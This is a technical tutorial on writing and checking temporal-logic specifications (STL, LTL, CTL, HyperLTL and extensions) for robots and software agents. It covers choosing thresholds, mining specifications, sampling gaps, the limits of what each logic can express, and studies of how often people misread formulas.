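The recovery rule contains four numbers besides the zeros: the 20 degrees that start the clock, the 10 degrees that stop it, the deadline w and the end of the outer window. Small changes to the angles can affect whether the robot meets the deadline, even though "the robot recovers promptly" could describe every version of the rule. On the balancing trace, the shortest deadline that the robot meets is 2 seconds. It falls to 1.5 seconds if the clock starts at 25 degrees instead of 20, and rises to 2.5 seconds if the clock stops at 5 degrees instead of 10.

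The choice of rule can decide which of two systems looks better. *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated four-legged robot and counted a run as a success if the average forward speed after the first second was within 15% of the commanded speed. A controller trained on a hand-written reward kept the robot from falling in all 20 runs at a commanded speed of 2.0 metres per second, but only one run counted as a success. A rule about falling would have given this controller a perfect score. Controllers trained in other ways passed both tests.

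Physics is the best source for a threshold when the physics is simple. A rigid block standing on its end tips over when its centre of mass moves past its lower edge. The angle θ at which this happens satisfies

tan θ = (half the width of the base) / (height of the centre of mass).

One task in the same paper involves a tall, narrow peg that tips over if tilted beyond 11.8 degrees, because half its width is only about a fifth of the height of its centre of mass. A rule that the peg must be upright when the gripper lets go should set its tilt limit below this angle.

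A tilt rule is harder to write for a balancing robot because its motors can stop a fall. Whether it can recover from 38 degrees depends on how fast it is moving and in which direction. An STL predicate can account for this because μ can combine several signals. For example, tilt + 0.2 × rate ≤ 45 limits the tilt the robot would reach in 0.2 seconds at its current rate. If the robot is at 38 degrees and leaning further at 40 degrees per second, the left side is 46 and the predicate is false. If it is at 38 degrees and swinging back at 32 degrees per second, the left side is 31.6 and the predicate is true. This rule is harder for colleagues to read and depends on a second working sensor.

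Standards and contracts supply numbers that several parties have already accepted. These numbers usually come with conditions, and a tester who leaves out the conditions changes the requirement. In Ničković's second case study, the DDR2 standard for computer memory sets how long a data signal must be stable before the signal that triggers a read. The required time depends on how steeply the signals rise and fall, so the monitor has to measure the slope as well as the delay. For a small balancing robot, there may be no applicable standard, and the 45 degrees may be an engineer's judgement. If so, it is better to record this in the test report than to let readers assume the number was calculated.

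The remaining source is data from earlier runs. It is convenient because a computer can do the work.

### Parametric formulas and specification mining

Parametric STL replaces some of the numbers in a formula with parameters. *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) gives two methods for computing all the parameter values for which a given trace satisfies such a formula. One follows the exact definition and solves the resulting system of linear conditions, and the other searches the space of possible values.

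The balancing trace is small enough to do this by hand. Replace the recovery angle in the rule with a letter c:

G[0,2](tilt > 20 → F[0,w](tilt ≤ c)).

For each deadline, there is a smallest angle c that lets the trace pass.

| Deadline w (s) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest c that passes (degrees) | 30 | 24 | 14 | 6 |

Any pair with a larger c or a longer w also passes, so the passing pairs form a region with a staircase edge. No single rule is best, and someone has to choose a point on the edge. The computation does not rule out the pairs in the first two columns, but they would be poor choices because they count the robot as recovered at an angle above the 20 degrees at which timing starts.

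In *Mining parametric temporal logic properties in model-based design for cyber-physical systems*, Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos work from a system instead of a single trace and infer the parameter ranges for which a property does not hold. One bad run can rule out a whole range. If a robot takes 2.5 seconds to recover in some run, it breaks the rule for every deadline shorter than 2.5 seconds.

Specification mining means extracting formulas from recorded behaviour. With a template, the user supplies the structure and the program finds the numbers, as in the table. Without one, the program must also search for the structure, which takes more computing time and often produces formulas that are harder to interpret. Fan and Kong's *Survey of Signal Temporal Logic Specification Mining* reviews 14 papers published since 2020, nine of which work without templates. Only two of the 14 generate new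 runs; the others use existing recordings. Eleven need runs labelled as acceptable or not. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics*, a 2026 paper, also uses labelled data. It looks for an MITL formula, which includes times, from a set of good traces and a set of bad ones, and reduces the task to an easier one without times.

Atasever and colleagues use an AI model that can interpret video to write the formulas. The model lists the events in a video demonstration, such as an object being close to the gripper and then at its goal, and then writes formulas with letters in place of all distances and times. The researchers set the numbers using 70% of the successful runs of the robot that will do the task. An upper limit on an error might be the 95th percentile of the observed values, and a deadline comes from the observed delays. The researchers keep a formula if about nine in ten of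 the remaining runs satisfy it. For a task in which the robot pushes a cube, all seven formulas passed this check.

They then used the formulas as a reward for training controllers in simulation. Across four manipulation tasks, with 128 test runs each, the robot achieved its goal at some point in 85.8% of runs and was still successful at the end in 67.0%. With the benchmark's hand-designed reward, the figures were 81.5% and 59.5%. These averages are good evidence that mined formulas can be useful for training, although they include one very bad result.

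In that result, the robot had to set a peg upright. It did so at some point in 59% of runs, but the peg was still upright at the end in only 5%. Atasever and colleagues trace this to the mined limit for "upright", which was 15.9 degrees, well beyond the 11.8 degrees at which the peg tips over. A peg at 14 degrees satisfied the predicate but fell over when the gripper released it. Checking the limit against the tipping angle would have exposed the error before any training. The benchmark counts a run as successful even if the gripper is still holding the peg, which may explain how such angles got into the successful runs. This also makes the comparison with other methods not quite fair, because the mined specification also required the robot to let go.

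A mined threshold describes what the system did, which may not have been safe. If the balancing robot was tested in a narrow corridor where it often leaned against the wall at 60 degrees, the mined limit would allow 60 degrees, and held-out runs from the same corridor would be consistent with that limit. Testing the robot against the mined limit can still be useful, for example to check whether a software update has changed its behaviour. But the tester needs a reason from outside the data to call it a safety limit.

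Setting a limit from a percentile needs care as well, because G fails if even one sample exceeds the limit. Suppose a tester has 100 good runs of nine samples each and sets the limit at the 95th percentile of all 900 tilts. About 45 samples lie above the limit. If each comes from a different run, almost half of the good runs break G(tilt ≤ limit). If the tester instead takes the highest tilt from each run and sets the limit at the 95th percentile of those 100 values, only about five runs break the rule.

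### What happens between samples

Suppose the robot carries a cup of water and the tester lowers the tilt limit to 35 degrees. A recorder that takes one sample a second records 5, 24, 30, 6 and 2 degrees. The highest sample is 30, so the run passes G[0,4](tilt ≤ 35). A recorder that takes a sample every half second also records 38 degrees at 1.5 seconds, so the same run fails the same formula.

Leaving out samples can only help a run pass a G rule, but it can make a run fail an F rule because, as Uzun and Açıkmeşe point out, the required event may occur between two samples and go unrecorded. Narrow windows are especially risky. On the half-second trace, G[1.6,1.9](tilt ≤ 20) passes because no sample falls inside the window, although the tilt is 38 degrees just before it and 30 just after.

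No number of samples proves anything about the moments between them unless the tester knows something about how the signal can move. The usual assumption is a bound L on its rate of change. If two neighbouring samples are a and b, and h seconds separate them, the signal can rise from a at rate L for only so long before it has to come back down to reach b in time. Its highest possible value in the gap is

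(a + b)/2 + L × h/2.

In the half-second trace, the gap that matters most for the original 45-degree limit is between the samples at 38 and 30 degrees. The formula gives a maximum possible tilt of 34 + L/4 degrees there, where L is the fastest the robot's tilt can change. If L is at most 44 degrees per second, this maximum is at most 45, so the pass on the samples holds for the whole continuous run. If L is 60 degrees per second, the tilt might have reached 49 degrees between the samples.

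The bound has to come from knowledge of the machine, such as its equations of motion or a limit on how hard it can be pushed. The trace alone can only show that a proposed bound is too low. Here the tilt drops from 30 to 14 degrees in half a second, so its rate must reach at least 32 degrees per second. Even this weak information is useful. In the one-sample-a-second record, the tilt drops by 24 degrees between 2 and 3 seconds. If it could also move at 24 degrees per second between 1 and 2 seconds, it could have reached 27 + 12 = 39 degrees there. The tester therefore had reason to distrust the pass at 35 degrees without any more samples.

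Fainekos and Pappas prove a more general result that also covers nested formulas. If the sampled signal keeps the rule by a margin larger than the most the signal can change in one sampling step, and some conditions on the windows and the length of the record hold, the continuous signal keeps the rule too. In one of their examples, the signal changes by at most 3 units per second and is sampled every 0.2 seconds, so it can change by up to 0.6 between samples. The margin is 0.7428, so the continuous signal also keeps the rule. A second example adds a disturbance of up to 0.1 in either direction, which raises the required margin by 0.2.

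This test is simple but conservative. The balancing trace has a margin of 7 degrees and a step of half a second, so the test works only for rates below 14 degrees per second, and the trace itself changes faster than that. Checking both ends of each gap allowed rates up to 44 degrees per second. If the general test fails, the continuous signal may or may not keep the rule.

Sampling also makes deadlines imprecise. Before applying their test, Fainekos and Pappas widen the window of every G by one sampling step at each end and narrow the window of every F by the same amount. For the recovery rule with w = 2, the inner window shrinks from [0,2] to [0.5,1.5]. For the 24-degree sample at 1 second, the window now runs from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, where the tilt is 38, 30 and 14 degrees. The trace fails this stricter rule, so the test can't guarantee that the continuous signal meets the two-second deadline,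 even though the samples do.

In the record, the tilt first rose past 20 degrees at some point between 0.5 and 1 second and came down to 10 between 2.5 and 3 seconds. Even if it crossed each angle only once, the recovery could have taken anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. Drawing straight lines between the samples, as Ničković's monitoring tool does, gives an estimate of about 1.92 seconds. This is sensible, but the verdict then depends on assuming that the tilt changed at a steady rate within each half second.

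The remedies are to sample more often or to leave a margin in the formula. Many circuit simulators can shorten their time steps near a threshold until they locate the crossing as accurately as needed, and Ničković recommends using this feature where possible. Someone testing a physical robot can't go back and take more samples, so they have to choose the sampling rate in advance. Chevallier and colleagues sample their medical robot's path more often where it is likely to hit furniture. They also have a machine-checked proof that their program evaluates formulas correctly over sampled signals, but this can't rule out a collision between two samples.

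A margin in the formula is easy to calculate. If the balancing robot's tilt never changes faster than 40 degrees per second and the recorder takes ten samples a second, the tilt can change by at most 4 degrees from one sample to the next. To establish that the tilt stays at or below 45 degrees, a tester can then check that every sample is at or below 41 degrees.

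## Deciding whether the logic can express the rule

Suppose the balancing robot runs on a battery and its owner wants a guarantee that it can always reach its charger. A tester who knows the recurrence pattern might write GF charger, but that formula requires the robot to keep returning to the charger, which the owner didn't ask for. A robot that waits in the next room with a full battery would violate the formula.

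No LTL formula can express the owner's rule, however the tester rewords it. An LTL formula applies to one run at a time, described by a fixed list of propositions, and has no general way to count steps or remember a value. STL adds numbers and deadlines but shares most of these limits. Researchers have built extensions that address nearly all of them, and a tester can often avoid needing an extension by recording extra information in the trace. Each remedy takes more computing time, reduces tool support or makes the rule harder to read.

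### Counting steps

Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, gave the standard example of a rule that LTL can't express. A proposition p must be true at every even step (0, 2, 4 and so on) and may be true or false at the others. This rule applies when a controller must run a self-check at every second step and may run extra ones.

The tempting formula is

p and G(p → X not p) and G(not p → X p).

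It forces p to alternate. A controller that checks itself at every step breaks the formula, although it runs all the required checks.

Wolper proved that no other formula works either. A formula with n X ("next") operators has the same truth value on all traces in which p is true for the first i steps, false once, and then true forever, provided i is greater than n. This is because each X moves the evaluation forward by only one step, while G, F and U range over the remaining steps without counting them. For example, a formula with two X operators has the same truth value for i = 3 and i = 4. But the trace with i = 3 satisfies the rule, since p is false at step 3, and the trace with i = 4 violates it, since p is false at step 4. The formula is therefore wrong about one of them. Formulas with more X operators fail in the same way for larger values of i.

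This result seems at odds with the term "expressively complete", which some authors had applied to LTL. They based it on Hans Kamp's 1968 proof that a logic with "until" can express any property of ordered steps that can be stated in first-order logic using "for every step", "for some step" and "earlier than". Wolper thought the term was a poor choice for computer science, since "earlier than" doesn't distinguish even steps from odd ones.

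The repair is a helper proposition q that keeps the beat:

there is a q such that q and G(q → X not q) and G(not q → X q) and G(q → p).

The first three parts make q true at exactly the even steps, and the last requires p whenever q is true. Adding "there is a q" to LTL gives Quantified Propositional Temporal Logic (QPTL). *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) uses the same technique to express that an event eventually happens at an odd position. However, Wolper notes that the decision problem for QPTL is nonelementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the computing time.

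Wolper's extension of LTL adds operators defined by simple grammars, and its decision problem is in the same complexity class as LTL's. Linear Dynamic Logic, described in *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018), attaches a regular expression to "always" and "eventually". The even-step rule becomes [(any any)\*] p, which means that p holds after every even number of steps.

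Someone who only has to check recorded traces can avoid all of this by using a short script to add a column for q to the trace, then checking the ordinary formula G(q → p). The rule then depends on the script as well as the formula. If the recorder drops one sample, q may be out of phase for the rest of the run.

LTL can count up to a fixed number. For a run of eight steps, the formula p and XX p and XXXX p and XXXXXX p fully expresses the even-step rule. TLA+, a language for designing concurrent software, is more limited in this respect. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) lists properties that TLA+ can't express.

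The rule that a computer turns on within ten steps of someone pressing the power button can't be written directly as a safety property in TLA+, because those properties concern a single state or a single step. LTL can express the rule with nested X operators, which count the steps. "Upright within two seconds" can be written the same way, using half-second steps.

Another of Wayne's examples is the rule that pressing "delete" and then "undo" restores the original state. This rule is also awkward to write in LTL, because the formula needs a separate case for every state the document could have been in. In TLA+, the workaround for both rules is again to add a helper variable that stores the history of states.

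### What could still happen

No LTL formula can express "the robot can always still reach its charger". A system satisfies an LTL rule when every run does, so removing runs can never make the system violate a rule it satisfied. Suppose the robot starts in the lab, and at each step it can stay where it is or drive between the lab and the charging room. It can always reach the charger, so the charger rule holds. If someone locks the door between the rooms, the only remaining run is the one in which the robot stays in the lab forever. That run was also possible with the door open, so every LTL rule that held then still holds. The charger rule no longer holds, so it can't be equivalent to any LTL rule. The same argument applies to STL.

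Rules about possibility need a branching-time logic, which describes a tree of possible futures instead of a single line. The best known is Computation Tree Logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and E. Allen Emerson proposed in 1981. CTL puts one of two letters before every temporal operator: A for "on all paths from here" and E for "on at least one path from here". The owner's rule is

AG EF charger,

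meaning that from every state the robot can get into, at least one path leads to the charger. Wayne's example of a possibility rule is that a player can win a game, which in CTL is EF win.

CTL cannot express every LTL formula. Graf (1984) proved that a linear-time and a branching-time logic were incomparable, because each had formulas with no equivalent in the other. CTL has no equivalent for the settling rule FG upright. Suppose a robot stands upright and someone may shove it at most once, at any time. After a shove, it leans for one step and then stays upright for good. Every run satisfies FG upright. The nearest CTL formula, AF AG upright, requires every run to reach a state after which leaning is impossible. The run without a shove never reaches such a state, because a shove always remains possible. A larger logic, CTL\*, contains both LTL and CTL.

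The main drawback of a possibility rule is that recorded runs are not enough to check it. A recorded visit to the charger shows that the robot could reach it from the earlier states in that run, but a recording without a visit doesn't show whether the robot could have reached it, since it may have been able to go and had no reason to. To check AG EF charger, the tester needs a model or a simulator that can restart from any state.

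An inaccurate model is also more dangerous for AG EF charger than for an LTL rule. Engineers often use models that allow more behaviour than the real machine has. If every run of such a model satisfies an LTL rule, every run of the machine does too. But AG EF charger can hold in the model and fail on the machine, because the path to the charger may exist only in the model.

To show that the charger is reachable from the starting state, a tester can ask an ordinary LTL model checker to prove G(not charger). If the proof fails, the counterexample is a run that reaches the charger. For a physical robot, it may be better to replace the possibility with a reserve:

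G(charge ≥ charge needed to drive back).

The rule can be written in ordinary STL once a program computes the needed charge from the robot's position. It can then be checked on every recording, but the verdict is reliable only if the estimate of the needed charge is accurate. If a corridor were blocked, the estimate would be wrong, but the verdict would not change.

### Comparisons between runs

Suppose the robot gets an energy-saving mode, and the requirement is that it must never be less stable in that mode than in normal mode. The table compares the usual trace, treated as a normal-mode run, with an invented saving-mode run under the same pushes.

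| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, normal mode (degrees) | 5 | 12 | 24 | 38 | 30 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Tilt, saving mode (degrees) | 5 | 12 | 26 | 43 | 35 | 17 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Each run satisfies G[0,4](tilt ≤ 45), so the violation appears only when someone compares the two. If the normal mode had reached 44 degrees at 1.5 seconds, the saving mode's 43 degrees at that time would not have violated the rule.

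Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the term "hyperproperty" in 2008 for requirements of this kind. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) gives their definition as a set of legal sets of behaviours. A system satisfies an LTL rule φ if its set of runs, L(S), lies inside L(φ), whereas it satisfies a hyperproperty if L(S) is itself one of the legal sets.

Many security requirements are hyperproperties. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) discusses noninterference, which requires that a secret input not affect what an outsider observes. For the invoice agent, this might mean that its messages to one supplier do not depend on another supplier's confidential prices. A tester can't establish this from a log of one conversation, even if no price appears in it. The tester has to change the confidential prices, repeat the conversation and compare the messages.

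Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended LTL with variables that stand for whole runs. In the resulting logic, HyperLTL, a version of the stability rule is

for all runs π and π′: (saving in π, normal in π′, and G(same push in π and π′)) → (F(fallen in π) → F(fallen in π′)).

In words, if the robot falls in saving mode, it also falls in normal mode under the same pushes.

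Self-composition achieves much the same with ordinary tools. The tester puts two copies of the robot into one simulation, sets one to saving mode and the other to normal mode, and gives both the same pushes. The pair counts as a single system whose trace contains two tilt signals, so an STL formula can compare them:

G[0,4](saving tilt ≤ normal tilt).

The runs in the table break this rule at 1 second, when the tilts are 26 and 24 degrees. *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2021) notes that model checkers for standard logics could verify some hyperproperties this way before logics such as HyperLTL existed.

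Comparing the tilts moment by moment may be too strict. If saving mode reacts a quarter of a second late, its tilt can be higher on the way down even if its peak is lower. Comparing the highest tilt in each run, or whether each robot fell, avoids this.

Self-composition can square the number of states, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. It also requires identical conditions in both runs, which are easy to arrange in a simulator and almost impossible with a physical robot. If sensor noise differs between runs, the normal mode could fail a comparison with itself. The tester then has to compare rates over many runs. Wayne counts all statistical properties, such as a limit on the 95th percentile of response times, as hyperproperties, and separate probabilistic logics exist for many of them.

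Some hyperproperties also require that for every run there exists a matching one. Running a fixed number of copies of the system side by side doesn't find the match. According to Finkbeiner, each switch between "for all" and "there exists" adds another exponential to the complexity of model checking HyperLTL.

### Total time in a state

"The robot must be upright for at least 50 of 100 samples" is easy to check with a spreadsheet but very awkward to write in STL. F requires one upright sample and G requires all of them. The direct way to express "at least 50" is to list every choice of 50 samples from the 100, require the robot to be upright at all the samples in a choice, and join the choices with "or". The number of choices is

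100! / (50! × 50!) ≈ 10²⁹.

Clever nesting can make the formula much shorter, but colleagues would still struggle to check it by reading it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add an operator C for this purpose. With a threshold τ and a window I, C holds if the formula after it is true for at least τ samples in the window. On the balancing trace, the tilt is at most 10 degrees at 0, 3, 3.5 and 4 seconds, so the robot is upright at four of the nine samples. The trace therefore satisfies a rule that requires four upright samples but violates one that requires five. Chen and colleagues state that STL cannot express cumulative time at all. That claim is too strong when the number of samples is fixed, because the long disjunction can express it, although that formula is impractical.

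The operator also has a robustness value, the τ-th largest margin in the window. The margins for "tilt is at most 10" on the balancing trace, from largest to smallest, begin with 8, 7, 5, 4 and −2 degrees. A rule that requires four upright samples therefore has a robustness of 4, and one that requires five has −2.

Some rules need to limit total time because short episodes are tolerable but their accumulation is not. One of the two case studies concerns an electricity standard that allows the voltage to exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute. The other concerns an artificial pancreas, which controls insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. One of its rules limits the time that blood glucose is above 180 mg/dL to less than a quarter of the day, or 360 minutes. One simulated day had three high periods of 170, 130 and 80 minutes. Any two of them total less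 than 360 minutes, but all three total 380. The monitor detected the violation at around 20:55, during the third period.

The operator is practical to monitor. Chen and colleagues' monitor keeps the values in the current window partly sorted as the window slides along the trace. It took about 200 seconds of computing time to check the combined voltage rule on 100 one-minute traces, while a naive version took 58,600 seconds. Their logic assumes evenly spaced samples.

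A tester without this tool can add a running count of upright samples to the trace and require the count to be at least 50 at the end. With either method, a total doesn't limit how long the robot can stay down at one time. A robot that lies on the floor for 50 samples in a row can satisfy "upright for at least 50 of 100", so the rule usually also needs a recovery deadline.

### Remembered values and oscillation

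The number in an STL predicate has to be fixed in advance. "Within a second of its peak, the tilt falls to half the peak" has no such number, because the peak differs from run to run. The freeze operator solves this by storing a signal's current value under a name for use later in the formula. STL with this operator is known as STL\*. If m := tilt means "store the current tilt as m", the rule is

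G[0,2] (m := tilt).((tilt > 20 and G[0,1](tilt ≤ m)) → F[0,1](tilt ≤ m/2)).

The formula treats a tilt above 20 degrees as a peak if the tilt doesn't go higher during the next second. In the balancing trace, the 24 degrees at 1 second isn't a peak because the tilt then rises to 38. The 38 degrees at 1.5 seconds is a peak, and a second later the tilt is down to 14, below the required 19. The 30 degrees at 2 seconds is also a peak, because the formula compares each tilt only with later ones. Half a second later the tilt is 14, below the required 15, so the trace satisfies the rule.

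Ghorbel and Prabhu (2024), in *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators (STL\*)*, report how long it takes to monitor formulas that store signal values for later comparison. A monitor may have to try every sample as the stored value, and with two stored values, every pair of samples. Their program checked a trace of 10,000 samples against a formula with two stored values in about 3 minutes, and took about 17 minutes to compute the robustness value. With three stored values, a trace of only 1,000 samples took 22 minutes. The first published algorithm was much slower, taking over an hour for 100 samples and one stored value. If a rule always compares a signal with its value a fixed time earlier, it takes less computation to add a delayed copy of the signal to the trace and compare the two in plain STL.

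Sometimes a rule refers to an unknown value that isn't the signal's value at any particular moment, such as the value around which a turning rate settles. The Hybrid Logic of Signals, from *Trace-Checking CPS Properties* (2020), can state that such a value exists and is at most 1.5 degrees per second.

Oscillation is harder to define. A balancing robot that rocks back and forth by 8 degrees never falls or leans past 10 degrees, so it satisfies every rule about falling and recovery. A rule about rocking should use the signed tilt, because the absolute tilt used in the trace records a swing from 8 degrees forwards to 8 degrees backwards as 8, 0, 8. The rule also has to define what counts as one swing, how regular the swings must be and how many make an oscillation.

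In *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues sort rules about signals into types and compare three logics. STL can express limits on values, and it can express rise time and overshoot if the rule doesn't require the signal to climb steadily. It can't limit the height of a spike or an oscillation, because that requires comparing the signal's values at different times. STL\* can do this for oscillations only if they are regular and the tester already knows their period, which Boufaied and colleagues consider unrealistic. Signal First-Order Logic, which lets a formula refer freely to times and values, can express every type. At the time of the paper, however, no tool supported it, and the general bound on monitoring time was exponential in the length of the trace.

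The same work suggests that plain STL can express most requirements in practice. Boufaied and colleagues classified 41 requirements for a satellite's attitude control system, which keeps the satellite pointing in the right direction. Only one requirement was about a spike and one about an oscillation. Another 17 concerned a quantity computed from other signals, such as the length of a vector, which a tester can calculate before applying STL. The remaining 22 were limits on values and rules about order. These requirements all come from one subsystem at one company, and those for a machine that must not shake could be very different.

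A rule about oscillations can instead describe the signal by its frequencies. Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli (2026) propose a logic for this, called S2TL, in *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification*. Its monitor takes a short stretch of signal around each moment and calculates the strength of each frequency in it. A predicate can then limit the strength of, say, all frequencies between 2 and 6 cycles per second. An oscillation shows up as a sharp peak at its frequency, so the tester doesn't have to describe the oscillation's shape.

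Mandrioli and colleagues compared S2TL with existing STL templates on requirements for a drone and an aircraft. The STL templates worked only on traces whose commands changed in steps or stayed constant between set points. S2TL also worked when commands changed gradually, and it tolerated constant offsets and high-frequency noise much better. Where both applied, the two approaches captured the intended property about equally well. S2TL also requires the user to choose how long a stretch of signal to analyse. A longer stretch separates neighbouring frequencies better but locates the oscillation less precisely in time. The sampling rate limits any method, so with one sample every half second, none can reliably detect rocking faster than one cycle per second.

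### Unknown numbers of objects

An LTL formula has a fixed list of propositions, and an STL formula has a fixed list of signals, but a robot's camera may see no pedestrians in one frame and five in the next. If there can never be more than five, the tester can give each pedestrian its own signals and write the rule five times. Without such a limit, no finite formula written this way can cover every pedestrian.

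The usual workaround is to reduce the scene to one number before applying the logic. For example, G(distance to nearest pedestrian ≥ 2) covers any number of people. This works badly if the camera loses someone. Suppose pedestrian A is 3 metres away and pedestrian B is 8. If the software stops detecting A, the recorded distance to the nearest pedestrian jumps from 3 to 8 metres, so the perception failure makes the run look safer.

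To catch this failure, a rule has to require that every pedestrian in one frame also be in the next, unless that person has left the field of view. Yang and Deshmukh, in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, present Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic, which has the features this rule needs. Its formulas can range over all objects in a frame and refer to the same object in other frames. They can also use an object's type and the perception software's confidence in the detection, and compare the positions and areas of bounding boxes, the rectangles the software draws around objects. Yang and Deshmukh illustrate the logic with street video in which pedestrians' boxes disappear, for example because something blocks the view. *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (2025) cites related spatio-temporal logics, including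 SpaTeL for networked systems.

These formulas depend on the software giving the same person the same identity in every frame. If it swaps two identities, the rule can pass or fail for the wrong reason. More seriously, the rule covers only people the software has detected at least once. A pedestrian it never detects has no entry in the trace, so finding the missed detection requires a separate record of who was there.

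### Words without a measurable definition

The LTL formula G(not harm) is correct but useless until the labelling function defines "harm". LTL can express that harm must never happen, or that a warning must come before it, but it can't define harm. Wayne similarly argues that someone who can't formalise the human notion of a bird can't prove that an app recognises birds. Wayne adds that the same holds for every formal method, and that many important properties are of this kind.

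One solution is to substitute something measurable. For a small robot, "harm" might become "the force on a person exceeds a set limit". The formula can then be checked, but it covers only injuries caused by excessive force, so a robot that blocks a fire exit still satisfies it.

People can also judge each case and record the result as a proposition. Suppose the invoice agent must not pay when there is reasonable doubt about an invoice. The company could define some warning signs, such as changed bank details or an amount more than twice the supplier's average, and require a review whenever one appears:

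G(warning → ((not pay) W reviewed)).

A tester can check this rule on every log. It requires the review to come before the payment and lets the reviewer decide what is reasonable. Sometimes the word "reasonable" instead hides a conflict between two rules, in which case the rules need priorities.

A trained classifier or a language model can label far more states than people can, but temporal operators can magnify its errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly reports harm in 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent. A harmless run of 100 steps passes G(not harm) only if the classifier is right at every step, and the probability of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The monitor would therefore reject about 63% of such runs. Under F, false detections can instead make the monitor accept runs it should reject. For example, a run with no apology passes F(apology) if the classifier wrongly detects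 one at a single step. The test report should therefore include the classifier's error rates alongside the formula.

### Which language for which rule

| Kind of rule | Example | Suitable language | Workaround in LTL or STL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of named events | No payment before approval | LTL | None needed |
| Limits and deadlines on measured quantities | Upright within two seconds | STL | None needed |
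| Counting without an upper bound | A self-check at every even step | QPTL or Linear Dynamic Logic | Record a helper proposition |
| Possibility | The robot can always still reach its charger | CTL | Require enough charge for the drive back |
| Comparison between runs | Never less stable in saving mode than in normal mode | HyperLTL | Run two copies under the same pushes |
| Total time | Upright for at least 50 of 100 samples | Cumulative-time STL | Record a running count |
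| Comparison with an earlier value | The tilt halves within a second of its peak | STL\* | Record a delayed copy if the delay is fixed |
| Oscillation of unknown period | No rocking between 2 and 6 cycles per second | S2TL | Compute the strength of those frequencies first |
| Unknown number of objects | No pedestrian vanishes between frames | Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic | Write one copy per object if the number has a limit |
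| Word without a measurable definition | Do no harm | None | Use a measurable substitute or recorded judgements |

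## Checking that the formula says what was meant

The formulas not G epoxy and G(not epoxy) contain the same symbols in a different order. The first means "the robot is not always on the epoxy floor", and the second means "the robot is never on the epoxy floor". In their tutorial on robot specifications, Tumova and colleagues describe a robot that should avoid the epoxy floor, but their printed formula contains not G epoxy.

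The tutorial's robot starts at a charger in the lab, off the epoxy, so it satisfies not G epoxy at step 0 and could spend the rest of the run on the epoxy without breaking the rule as written. The same formula contains GF recharge, although the tutorial's list of propositions includes "charger" but not "recharge". A program can detect the unknown name, but a syntax check won't reveal the misplaced negation, because not G epoxy is a valid formula with a different meaning. Readers can recover the intended rule from the explanation below the formula, but a planner or monitor has only the formula.

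### How well people read and write formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to study mistakes in LTL after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The group ran four rounds of surveys over two years. The first collected likely mistakes from 90 students. The other three tested 57 students, 29 researchers with some LTL experience, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

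Writing a formula for an English sentence was the hardest task. Each student group got 47% of these answers wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. When they put a formula into English instead, the student groups got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. For example, when a sentence requires y from the time x holds onward, someone might write G(x → y), which requires y only at the steps where x holds, instead of G(x → G y). In reading formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 took U for weak until, so they thought the formula allowed the awaited event never to happen.

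*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of misreading U. A reader may take `motor U upright` to mean that the motor turns off once the robot is upright, but that meaning requires `motor U (upright and not motor)`.

A later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected over 3,000 answers in five surveys. The first three groups in the table answered questions about finite-trace LTL. The surveys differed, so the columns are easier to compare than the rows.

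| Group | Wrong when matching a trace to a formula | Wrong when describing a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students on a course about autonomous agents, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logics, and some colleagues | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
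| Embedded-systems students after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

Every group was best at matching traces and worst at writing formulas. Training can help a lot, since after a lecture the 2023 students on the agents course had correctly answered 92% of an earlier survey on standard LTL. But researchers in the field still got a third of their formulas wrong.

Approving a safety rule is a different task, because the reader has to consider every run that the rule allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with 62 people, most of them unfamiliar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations from a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with an STL rule for the blue robots' plans. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the rule would win, a losing plan could also satisfy it, or no plan could satisfy it.

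Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who approved every rule would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve rules, and when a rule allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right, possibly because they stopped after finding one winning plan. Their confidence was barely higher when they were right, and participants who knew formal methods were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Some rules appeared as English text or decision trees instead of formulas. Participants preferred the text but weren't significantly more accurate with it.

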